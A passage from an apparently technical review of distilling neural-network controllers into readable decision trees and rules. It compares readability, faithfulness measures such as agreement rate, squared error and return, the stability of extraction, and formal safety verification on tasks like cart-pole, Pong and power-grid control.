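The sizes count parameters, as in the Mountain Car example above, so they are not comparable with VIPER's node counts.

ORCAID's clearest success is on the Inverted Double Pendulum, where two poles must be balanced end to end on a cart. Slight errors in the force topple the poles, and ordinary trees, which can apply only a fixed set of forces, achieved almost no return. ORCAID does worst on Half Cheetah and on Reacher, in which a robot arm must move its tip to a target. Adding rules helps less as the tree grows. On Reacher, deepening the tree by one level more than doubled its size, from 457 to 956, but raised the return only from 80% to 82%.

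On the Inverted Pendulum, a version of cart-pole with a force that can vary in strength, the smallest model was among the best. It was a single Cubist formula with four parameters, and it earned 101% of the return of a network with 700 hidden units. Cubist models with two to ten rules matched the network's outputs more closely but earned only 63% to 98% of its return. The differences between the methods in the table mean little for this task because the standard errors are around ten percentage points.

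Percentages of the network's return also depend on what level of performance scores zero, so 80% doesn't mean the same loss on every task. On Lunar Lander, an ordinary tree with two levels of tests earned −130% because crashes lose points.

Results on Half Cheetah vary widely between studies. VIPER's tree reached 96% of its network's return with 9,757 nodes, and ORCAID reached 78% with 3,215 parameters. Kohler and colleagues report that trees with at most 64 nodes matched their network. The three groups trained their networks with different algorithms, and one network may have learned a simpler way of running than another. The size of the rules seems to depend on the network as well as the task. Kohler and colleagues' small trees failed on Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged robot that have to stay upright.

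### Which rules can a person work through?

A tree written entirely in readable symbols can still be too large to understand. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, limit trees to three levels of tests, and so to at most seven tests and eight leaves. They acknowledge that the exact limit is debatable, but consider a tree with 68 tests very complex for humans. By that standard, only one of VIPER's four trees above, the one for cart-pole, is readable.

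Whether a tree is small enough to be useful depends on what the reader wants to know. The Atari Pong tree is at most 16 levels deep, so anyone can find out why the paddle moved up by making at most 16 comparisons. To find out whether the paddle ever moves away from an approaching ball, the reader would have to check all 385 leaves. An investigator could use such a tree to reconstruct a single decision after an accident, provided that the tree itself was controlling the machine, but an operator could not use it to anticipate the machine's next move. Kohler and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call VIPER's trees explainable, because the rules behind any action can be listed, but not interpretable, because people cannot do the computations themselves.

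Short rules can also be hard work. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole up and hold it upright. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print a controller for it with four rules, where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the pole's free end and $v$ its angular velocity, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the signs rearranged, it is:

```
A:  0.24y + 0.97v          is at least 0.60
B:  0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89v  is at least 0.87
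C:  0.39y + 0.87v - 0.30x  is at least 0.33

A and B          ->  torque = 6.07 - 4.94x - 4.66y
A but not B      ->  torque = 3.47 - 1.11x - 1.04y - 1.41v
C but not A      ->  torque = 2.54x - 1.05y - 1.55
neither A nor C  ->  torque = 2.74x + 3.20y - 2.80
```

When $x = 0.9$, $y = 0.5$ and $v = 0.50$, the sum in A is 0.12 + 0.485 = 0.605, so A holds. The sum in B is 0.821, so B fails. The second rule then gives a torque of 3.47 − 0.999 − 0.52 − 0.705 = 1.25. If the velocity drops by 0.01 to 0.49, the sum in A is only 0.595 and A fails. C holds, with a sum of 0.351, and the third rule gives a torque of 2.286 − 0.525 − 1.55 = 0.21, about a sixth of the previous value.

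A patient reader can find this jump with a pocket calculator, which would be much harder with the network's weights. But few people would notice it just by reading the rules. By contrast, each line of an ordinary tree with about the same return on Pendulum is a trivial comparison, such as "is the angular velocity at most 0.48?", but the listing is more than 200 lines long.

### What a parameter count leaves out

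Most papers use the number of nodes or parameters as a proxy for readability. Counting is free and repeatable, whereas Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe testing people as costly, specific to the audience and potentially biased. Size also sets a rough limit on readability, because nobody can hold thousands of parameters in mind. But a count does not distinguish a weighted sum from a simple comparison, or a region that corresponds to a recognisable phase of the movement from an arbitrary one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues concede that a thousand simple but arbitrary rules may explain less than a few complex ones that make physical sense.

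Size comparisons also depend on what is counted. For an ordinary tree, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues multiply the number of variables by the number of leaves and add the number of tests on the way to each leaf. A Half Cheetah tree with a single test would then have a size of 17 × 2 + 2 = 36. Under the definition they use for ORCAID, the same tree would have a size of 15: one coefficient in the test, two uses of the test, and six torques in each of the two leaves. Their formula therefore overstates the size of ordinary trees when there are many variables. Pendulum has only three, so the effect there is slight and doesn't account for ORCAID's advantage of 59 against 1,625.

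To measure more than size, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the rules from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. On Mountain Car, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree's 2.1. On Half Cheetah, the ordinary tree scored slightly higher, 3.0 to 2.6, although it earned far less reward. The ratings depend partly on size, since some of the questions are directly about whether there are too many regions or parameters. No one has shown that the ratings agree with human judgement, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave that to future work.

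Kohler and colleagues instead measure how long a computer takes to produce an action, assuming that a model that needs less computation is easier to follow. Their trees took 79 microseconds as plain Python programs, and the networks took 466. The same trees took 236 microseconds when run through a standard machine-learning library. Much of the trees' speed advantage therefore comes from the software used to run them, which doesn't affect how readable the rules are.

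### Rules need meaningful variables

The rules so far refer to quantities that people understand, such as angles, speeds and positions. A rule that compares the brightness of two pixels is just as short as one about distance and speed, but a reader learns nothing from it. For Atari Pong, VIPER's network takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, which Bastani and colleagues extract from the image beforehand. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because most verification needs a physics model that uses such variables anyway.

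Kohler and colleagues likewise give their trees the coordinates of the objects on the screen, read from the game's memory. Each test uses a single variable or the difference between two, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. These differences are distances, so the tests that use them are oblique but still easy to understand.

Meaningful variable names can help people find a fault in a program. In one of Kohler and colleagues' Pong programs, one of the six tests used the vertical position of the opponent's paddle where it should have used that of the ball. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake did no harm there, but it reduced performance in a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle variable with the ball variable, the program played the normal game as well as before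 and no longer lost performance in the modified one.

Someone has to choose the variables, and the rules cannot make up for an omission. In the submarine game Seaquest, a controller whose inputs leave out the oxygen gauge cannot learn to surface when oxygen runs low. In Ms. Pac-Man, methods that detect objects may treat the maze walls as background, although the player needs them to navigate. Too many variables are also a problem. Seaquest has 172, which makes 14,706 possible pairs to compare. Kohler and colleagues therefore remove variables that never change in the recordings, which leaves 54 variables and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the program ran out of memory on the games with the most variables. However, a removed variable may change when the controller is in use.

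A vehicle has no game memory to read from, so if it relies on cameras, it will usually need a learned perception system to turn images into distances and speeds. The rules don't describe how that system works. Suppose a rule applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres, but the perception system reports 45 metres for an obstacle that is 25 metres away. The vehicle doesn't brake, even though the rule works as written, and nobody can find the cause of the wrong distance by reading the rules, however readable they are. This is less of a problem for systems like cart-pole, where ordinary sensors measure the angle and position directly.

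### Training the rules directly

People who need to understand a controller could train readable rules from the start instead of a network. Cynthia Rudin made the general case for this approach in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Vos and Verwer cite her for the claims that explanations of an opaque model cannot capture its full complexity and so can mislead, and that readable models do not always perform worse. Applied to controllers, the argument is that if a small set of rules does everything the network does, the rules could control the machine themselves, and if it does not, anyone who relies on it to understand the network will sometimes be wrong. This is an objection to using rules as an explanation, but not to extracting rules from a network and then running them.

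The usual reply is that rules are harder to train directly and may perform worse. Vos and Verwer tested this by comparing VIPER with a method that finds the best possible tree of a given size. Their method needs a complete list of the task's states. Let $x_{s,a}$ be how often the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for slightly less. A solver then maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$$

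where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The solver has to respect two kinds of constraint. The frequencies must be consistent, so the controller leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, allowing for the discount on later steps. And the controller must be a small tree, in which each node tests one variable against one threshold, each leaf gives one action, and $x_{s,a}$ is zero unless $a$ is the action at the leaf that $s$ reaches. Given enough time, the solver proves that no better tree of that size exists.

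They allowed both methods three levels of tests and two hours on each of 13 small tasks. In the scores, 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the best return of any controller, however complex. Both methods reached 1.00 on three tasks. The other ten were:

| Task | States | VIPER | Direct training | Proved optimal for its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
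| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
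| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |

VIPER's teacher here was the best possible controller, so VIPER's low scores do not come from a badly trained network. One cause is visible in Frozen Lake, where the controller has to cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. Any move may slide off to one side. On the largest grid, the teacher often travels through the right-hand part, so VIPER uses some of its eight leaves to imitate the teacher there. But a tree that small cannot follow the teacher's whole route, and its runs never reach that part. Too few leaves remain for the left-hand side, where the tree falls into holes. Direct training uses all of its leaves for places that the tree visits.

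Copying a controller exactly can also take many more rules than matching its performance. On a navigation task with 125 states, a tree that reproduced the best controller in every state needed 68 tests, while a directly trained tree with seven tests earned the same return. The smaller tree is enough for someone who wants to run the rules themselves, but using a tree to prove something about the original controller may require all 68 tests.

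Where the solver proved its tree optimal, the remaining loss comes from limiting the tree to a readable size. This loss is 4% to 5% on the two smaller Frozen Lake grids and zero on the traffic lights. The score of 0.68 on the largest grid could be due to the eight-leaf limit or to the solver running out of time. In tic-tac-toe, VIPER reached 0.80 in about 21 seconds, while direct training reached 0.43 in two hours on a problem with 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints.

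Physical systems are harder still, because their states are continuous. Even the coarse grid described earlier for Half Cheetah has far more points than any solver could list. Direct methods that learn from simulation don't need such a list, but their measured results are poor. One, mentioned earlier, reached barely half the full return on cart-pole. Another trains a tree with soft thresholds and then hardens them, and it did no better than random actions in Vos and Verwer's tests. Kohler and colleagues' editable programs handle Atari games and some simulated robots, but they all began as copies of a network.

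## How is faithfulness measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers compare extracted rules with the original network in four main ways. They count matching actions, average the squared difference between actions, compare returns, or prove that the two controllers are equal everywhere. The same rules can do well on one measure and badly on another, and each result depends on the states used for the comparison.

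### Four measures

For a network $\pi$, a surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ and a set $D$ of sampled states, the agreement rate is

$$A_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. The set $D$ varies between studies. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use the states that the network visits while it is in control. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree from a network that reroutes electricity in a simulated grid, and they kept only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit. In both cases the states come from the network's runs, so the agreement rate may be quite different in the states to which the rules themselves lead.

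A high agreement rate can also be trivial. If a network coasts in 95% of states, the rule "always coast" agrees with it 95% of the time. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action throughout its recorded runs, and the tree extracted from it was a single leaf that matched it perfectly.

Controllers with continuous outputs need a different measure. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error:

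$$\text{MSE}_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\left\|\hat{\pi}(s) - \pi(s)\right\|^2$$

Mean squared error cannot distinguish many small errors from a few large ones. It is 0.01 for rules whose steering command is off by 0.1 in every state, and also for rules that are exactly right in 99% of states and off by 1 in the rest. An error of 1 might be enough to steer the vehicle off the road.

The ratio of returns, $G_{\hat{\pi}} / G_{\pi}$, comes from complete runs (1,000 per model in ORCAID's tests) and captures the effects of errors that build up in the closed loop. But the surrogate and the network visit different states, so the ratio doesn't compare their actions in the same state.

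The strictest measure is equality on a whole domain $S$, where $\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)$ for every $s$ in $S$. If there are few states, a program can check them all, as with the 68-test tree that reproduced a controller in all 125 states of a navigation task. A continuous domain requires proofs about whole regions, like Thrun's for the robot arm. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) list compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks exact solvers can take on, but say scale remains a major difficulty. For continuous actions, a more realistic target is a limit $\varepsilon$ on the largest difference between $\hat{\pi}(s)$ and $\pi(s)$ anywhere in $S$. Whether a given $\varepsilon$ is small enough for safety depends on how the physical system responds to errors. Even exact equality does not show that the network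 was right, or that $S$ contains every state the machine will meet.

### Nine matches out of ten, and no reward

In the corridor example from Bastani and colleagues, a cell-by-cell count shows how misleading matching actions can be as a measure of faithfulness. If the cells are numbered from −9 to 9, the start is cell 0, the door worth 30 is in cell −8 and the end worth 29.5 is cell 9. A run can last up to 30 steps, but both imitations finish after ten actions.

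| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in which it acts | 0 to −9 | 0 to 9 |
| What the best controller does there | Left in cells 0 to −7, through the door in −8, left in −9 | Left in cells 0 to 8, right in 9 |
| Matching actions | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

In each end cell only one action is available, so one match in each column is automatic.

The appendix to the paper gives error rates of 1/30 and 29/30 for the two imitations, dividing by the full 30 steps. The first is correct on that basis, but the second should be 9/30, because the run to the right contains only nine wrong actions. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that the second rate doesn't shrink towards zero as the corridor gets longer, and the corrected rate approaches one third.

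Bastani and colleagues address this by measuring how much reward each action loses. The loss is $V(s) - Q(s, \hat{\pi}(s))$, the difference between the reward the best controller would get from state $s$ and the reward it would get if it took over just after the surrogate's action. For the imitation that goes left, the loss is zero until cell −8, where walking past the door loses 30. For the one that goes right, the first eight wrong steps lose nothing, because the best controller could still turn round and reach the door in time. From cell 8 it needs 17 steps, and 22 remain. The ninth wrong step reduces the best achievable reward from 30 to 29.5, a loss of 0.5.

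The totals, 30 and 0.5, are exactly the returns that the two imitations lose. Bastani and colleagues prove that this always holds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right] = J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*)$$

The states $s_t$ are those the surrogate visits, and $J$ is again the negated return. An evaluation therefore has to weight errors by their consequences to predict how well the rules will perform. The individual penalties also identify the step at which a run went wrong, which the total return cannot do.

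### Agreement and return in trained controllers

Higher agreement does not always mean higher return in trained controllers either. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must fire its engines to land softly. For this task, Qian and colleagues extracted a tree and a logistic regression from one network. The logistic regression scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and favours the highest-scoring action. Dmitruka and Freivalds extracted a single tree and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 trees.

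| Network | Surrogate | Agreement rate | Return compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |
| Power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 123.2% |

The two trees agree with their networks almost equally often, but one loses more than half of its network's return and the other gains almost a quarter. On the power grid, a difference of 15 percentage points in agreement makes almost no difference to the return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also reports a mismatch between agreement and performance in two Atari games. A surrogate with 82.9% agreement played Ms. Pac-Man poorly, while one with 54.7% played Road Runner slightly better than its network.

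A surrogate that earns much more reward than its network is not behaving like it. Such a result depends as much on the network as on the rules. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe their network as only partly trained and note that it chose actions partly at random, so it sometimes took a poor one, whereas the tree always takes the same action in a given state. They compared the tree's choices with the network's most probable action, which is not always the one the network took. The tree's choice was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of test states, but that is little help to someone who needs to know which of the three to expect.

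Controllers that earn equal returns can also behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour trained a network to balance a pole with a continuously variable force and extracted a tree with at most seven levels of tests. The reward was one point for every step on which the pole stayed within a set angle. The network scored the maximum of 1,000, and so did the tree in each of 50 test runs. But the network held the pole nearly still with small, smooth corrections. The tree rapidly switched the force from one direction to the other, which kept the pole swinging and would wear out the motor on a real machine.

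The reward in cart-pole is also easy to earn. Bastani and colleagues tested a tree and a network that both earned the full 200 points, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling towards the upright position.

Mean squared error is no more reliable a guide to return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that rules with a lower error can earn a lower return, because small deviations compound. One reason is that mean squared error ignores the direction of errors. Suppose one set of rules always pushes a cart 0.1 too far to the right, while another alternates between 0.1 too far right and 0.1 too far left. Both have the same mean squared error, but the first cart drifts steadily away while the second stays roughly where it should.

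### What a close match can leave out

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asked whether a surrogate that closely matches a network also captures what makes the network good at its task. The study concerns prediction, not control, and its surrogates are linear formulas. For each of three datasets, Eshbaugh trained a neural network on the data, a linear model on the same data, and a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. The match between network $f$ and surrogate $g$ is the "linearity score":

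$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

The faithfulness score is $R^2$ computed against the network's outputs. A score of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces those outputs exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always giving their average. The same statistic computed against the true values measures how well each model predicts them.

The first dataset, noisy points from the curve $y = x\sin(x)$, was a check that the linearity score works. The network fitted the points well ($R^2 = 0.98$), no straight line could, and the score was −0.01.

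The second contained medical insurance costs, and there the surrogate matched the network closely, with a score of 0.92. But it predicted the true costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model trained on the data. Someone who wanted a simple formula for insurance costs would have done better to use that linear model.

The size of that gap is a little suspicious. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits over the same population, the difference between 0.78 and 0.67 could only come from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, and training would rarely leave such an easy improvement unmade. Part of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure or how the data were split.

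An R² of 0.92, for example, leaves 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, and the network's advantage over a simple formula may lie in that 8%. For a controller, this might be the hard braking it does once an hour.

### The same action for different reasons

Two controllers can also choose the same action in response to different inputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this separately from agreement in output. Their work concerns language models only, and asks whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. In the main experiment, eleven models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model $M$, the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured one answer over the other, $\ell_M$, and how much this changed when they deleted one sentence from the prompt, $\Delta\ell_M$. For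 a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, the two measures are

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T) \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

where $r^2$ is the squared correlation. Over all pairs of models, the median was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. So models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. Some of the agreement in answers simply reflects that both models were right. The gap narrowed when the researchers looked separately at questions whose correct answer was yes and those whose correct answer was no, and it reversed when they kept only questions that both models had answered correctly.

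These models were not trained to imitate one another and don't control machines, so the figures don't apply to extracted rules. The method still works for testing those rules, since anyone who can query a network can change one input and check whether the network and the rules respond in the same way.

The power-grid study shows why this would be worthwhile. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much each controller depended on it. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, especially line 11. The tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, especially on which busbar (a shared conductor in a substation) one particular element was attached to. Such results can be misleading when inputs are correlated, as these probably are, but the difference still matters. An operator reading the tree would conclude that the controller mostly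 responds to switch positions, and might not expect it to react when a line becomes overloaded and no switch has moved. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may do badly if a familiar arrangement of switches occurs with unfamiliar electrical loads.

The Pong program that tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball had the same kind of fault, and counting matching actions in normal play would not have exposed it.

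### Rare and unfamiliar states

Random samples contain few rare states, and an average gives those few little weight. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures agreement on 20,000 state-action pairs that its trees did not see in training. Even if a tree matched its network on all of 20,000 independent samples, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%, at 95% confidence. A tree that acts 50 times a second could then differ from the network once every 133 seconds on average. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because successive states in a run are nearly alike, not independent.

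In a large tree, there are also few samples for checking each rule. The deeper trees in that study have about 4,200 leaves each, so 20,000 samples provide fewer than five per leaf on average. Since a few common situations account for most samples, many leaves may have none, and the rules at those leaves have not been compared with the network.

Researchers can look for rare states deliberately. The power-grid study did this with an 85% threshold, and Al-Tamari and Kadour added noise to the network's actions to push the pole close to falling, then recorded how the network recovered. Both used the resulting states for training, but they are just as useful for testing. Results for these states need to be kept separate from those for ordinary states, or the average will hide them again. Even a good average over stressed states isn't enough. In one test run, the grid's decision tree completed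 the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit.

Rules and networks also extrapolate differently beyond the range of the training data. If a tree's last test on a pole's angle is "greater than 0.15 radians", an ordinary leaf gives the same force at 0.2 radians as at 0.5. The network's output may keep rising, level off or do something else, and close agreement below 0.15 radians doesn't show which.

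Eshbaugh's third dataset, of Californian house prices, shows that a linear surrogate can match a network just as closely where the network has become unreliable. Training used only the middle 80% of the income range, where the linearity score was about 0.65. The score fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth but stayed at about 0.65 in the richest tenth. Yet in the richest tenth the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate, which had been clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range, was now slightly more accurate.

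### Different trees from the same network

Extracting rules twice from the same network can produce different rules. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated an extraction 100 times on breast cancer data, using decision trees limited to three levels of tests. The most common tree structure appeared in only 11 repetitions. With a stabilised procedure, which could go from 1,000 generated examples to as many as 100,000, the same structure appeared in 94.

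The instability arises because tree-fitting algorithms choose one test at a time. When two tests separate the data almost equally well, a few different examples can change which one the algorithm chooses. *Approximation Trees* (2018) points out that a change near the top of the tree affects everything below it, so an explanation may depend more on the particular sample than on the network. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that rule extraction generates its training data at random, which makes a stable structure hard to guarantee.

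Vidal and Ferry describe the underlying difficulty as the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many models can perform almost equally well while relying on different features. In extraction, this means that different trees can have high agreement rates with the same network. If two trees each match a braking controller in 97% of states, but one mainly tests distance and the other mainly tests speed, the agreement rate doesn't establish that either tree gives the network's reasons.

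Trees with different structures can still behave the same way. In the breast cancer example, the most common tree begins by testing the radius of the largest cell nuclei, and the next most common begins with their perimeter, which gives nearly the same information. Two trees can even apply the same tests in a different order and give identical outputs for every input. Counting how often trees from repeated extractions choose the same action is therefore more informative than comparing their diagrams.

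Instability matters a great deal when the rules are meant to explain the network, but little when they replace it, since only one tree will run and engineers can test that one. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) therefore assesses four tree algorithms on stability as well as on fidelity and interpretability. All of these studies concern prediction. Extracting rules from a controller may be even less stable, because in a DAgger loop a small change in the first tree also changes the states from which the next tree learns.

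### What a faithfulness report would contain

A good report on faithfulness would specify the purpose of the rules and the states they cover, for example pole angles up to 0.2 radians at speeds within given limits. It would give the agreement rate or error separately for the states the network visits, the states the rules visit and the critical states. For comparison, it would include the score of a trivial rule, such as always taking the most common action. It would also give the largest difference between the rules and the network, the state in which it occurs, and whether a proof or only a search supports the claim that no larger difference exists.

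For complete runs, the report would compare returns and physical quantities that the reward leaves out, such as how often the force changes direction and how close the system comes to an unsafe state. It would describe what happens when one input changes while the others stay fixed, especially if those inputs normally move together. It would also show, across perhaps 20 extractions with different random samples, how often the resulting rules agree and whether they test the same variables.

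Someone who plans to run the rules in place of the network can skip most of the comparison between the two and test the rules directly. Bastani and colleagues, who wanted a controller they could verify, report the returns of VIPER's trees but not their agreement rates. Someone who uses the rules to explain the network needs the full comparison, even if people find the rules convincing. A list of situations where the rules and the network are known to differ may be most useful to these readers, so that they know when to stop relying on the rules.

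## Are rules easier to prove safe than the network itself?

Testing the rules covers only some states, but a decision tree also allows a proof about every state in a region. A person can do the proof by hand if the tree is tiny. A tree is far easier to analyse than a network for a single decision, but the advantage is smaller and less certain over a long sequence of decisions. Tools that analyse the network directly have also improved since VIPER appeared in 2018, and some of the original reasons for extracting a tree no longer hold.

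### How a solver checks a tree

Suppose that a cart stands on a track at a position $x$ between −1 and 1, and that a tree with one test moves it at every step:

```
Is x greater than 0?
   yes -> move 0.3 to the left
   no  -> move 0.3 to the right
```

We can prove that the cart never leaves the track by checking each leaf separately. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the next position is between −0.3 and 0.7. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the next position is between −0.7 and 0.3. Both ranges lie inside the track, so the track is an invariant. Checking one step is therefore enough to prove that a cart that starts on the track stays on it forever.

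Larger trees work the same way. Each test on the path to a leaf adds one linear inequality, so the states that reach the leaf form a region with flat sides (a box, if each test uses one variable). Inside the region, the action is constant or, in trees like ORCAID's, a linear function of the state. If the physics is also linear, the closed loop becomes a list of statements like "if the state satisfies these inequalities, this formula gives the next state".

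An engineer can pass that list to a solver such as Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The solver then checks whether any run breaks the property. If it proves that none does, the property holds for every state in the set. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample.

Many neural networks also consist of linear pieces. A common unit, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a single linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these cannot occur, but a solver has to work out which ones. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, by contrast, lists its 385 regions explicitly.

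### The proof that the Pong tree never loses

The toy version of Pong suits this method well because the ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed. Bastani and colleagues used a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, a ball with a vertical speed of 1 to 2 units per step, and a paddle that reaches 4 units to each side of its centre. Five numbers describe the state, giving the ball's position and velocity in two directions and the paddle's position.

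"Never loses" refers to an endless game, which no solver can check step by step. Bastani and colleagues instead proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps, which is enough time for the slowest ball to travel the full height twice. The same result applies again after each return, so the ball never gets past the paddle.

The formula has a copy of the state for the start and for each of the 40 steps, 205 variables in all. The tree and the rules of bouncing link each copy to the next. Sixteen leaves and 40 steps give 16⁴⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) conceivable sequences of leaves, but the conditions rule out nearly all of them early. Each verification task took just under five seconds.

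The first proof attempt produced the counterexample described earlier, in which the paddle jitters near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found that Z3 could complete the proof if they either added a node to the tree or left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. Lengthening the paddle works because the proof concerns the closed loop of controller and machine, so a better machine can make up for an imperfect controller.

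Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the controller wins Atari Pong, however simple its rules, because they had no equations for the game. They instead checked robustness, which depends only on the controller. A controller is robust to a distance $\varepsilon$ at some state if changing any or all of the state's variables by up to $\varepsilon$ each does not change its action. For a tree, a program finds the nearest point in each region that has a different action. The distance to the closest of these points is the limit of the tree's robustness at that state.

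The robustness check took under 3 seconds per state for the tree with 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues also checked a neural network using Reluplex, then a leading verification tool, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four states and gave no answer for a fifth within an hour. These figures support the claim that trees are far easier to verify, but this network was not the one the tree was trained to imitate. That network took screen images as input, so they trained a separate one on the same variables as the tree. Robustness is also a weak proxy for safety, since any sensible Pong controller has to switch from "up" to "down" somewhere, and a state near that switch need not be dangerous.

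### Two proofs for cart-pole and their limits

The physics of cart-pole is nonlinear because gravity's pull on the pole depends on the sine of its angle. Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. They then used Z3 to check whether the pole could tip beyond a set angle in the first ten steps, from any start with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it could not. A full run lasts 200 steps, so the proof covers a twentieth of it, and it applies to the linear approximation rather than the original equations.

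They also wanted to prove that the system settles towards the upright position. Neither the network nor its tree made it do so, so they trained a new tree, with three nodes and a linear formula in each leaf, to imitate a conventional controller from control theory. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that is zero at the upright position, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system must settle towards the upright position.

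A solver found one in 3.9 seconds for a more accurate approximation of the physics, and the proof covers all states in which each variable is within 0.03 of zero. However, the result involved no neural network, and the method covers only the leaf that contains the upright position and the states that reach that leaf. In effect, it verifies one linear formula, and engineers had methods for doing that long before neural controllers.

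### What is impossible in general

The quick proofs for Pong and cart-pole reveal little about how the difficulty grows. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) showed that, without a time limit, whether a tree-controlled system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state is undecidable, even when the action alone determines how the state changes. This means no program can give the right answer for every such system, however long it runs, because these systems can simulate any computer program, and no program can predict for all others whether they will ever reach a given point.

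With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A program can then always solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

Systems with neural controllers can also imitate any computer program, so in the worst case, replacing the network with a tree doesn't make the closed loop easier to verify. A single decision, however, is easier to check in a tree. Checking a linear property of a tree takes one small calculation per leaf, whereas the same kind of question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, and no known method answers NP-complete questions quickly in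 every case. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and a particular system may be easy to verify, as toy Pong was.

### Following sets of states through a tree

Checking the state only at each control step, as in the Pong proof, can miss safety violations when the machine moves continuously. A drone might be inside its safety corridor at every step and still leave it briefly in between. Schilling and colleagues developed the first method that also covers the time between steps for decision-tree controllers. It follows a whole set of states through time and encloses the set in a slightly larger shape that is easier to compute with. If this shape never touches an unsafe state, the system never reaches one. Contact with an unsafe state may indicate a real danger, or it may occur only because the shape is larger than the true set.

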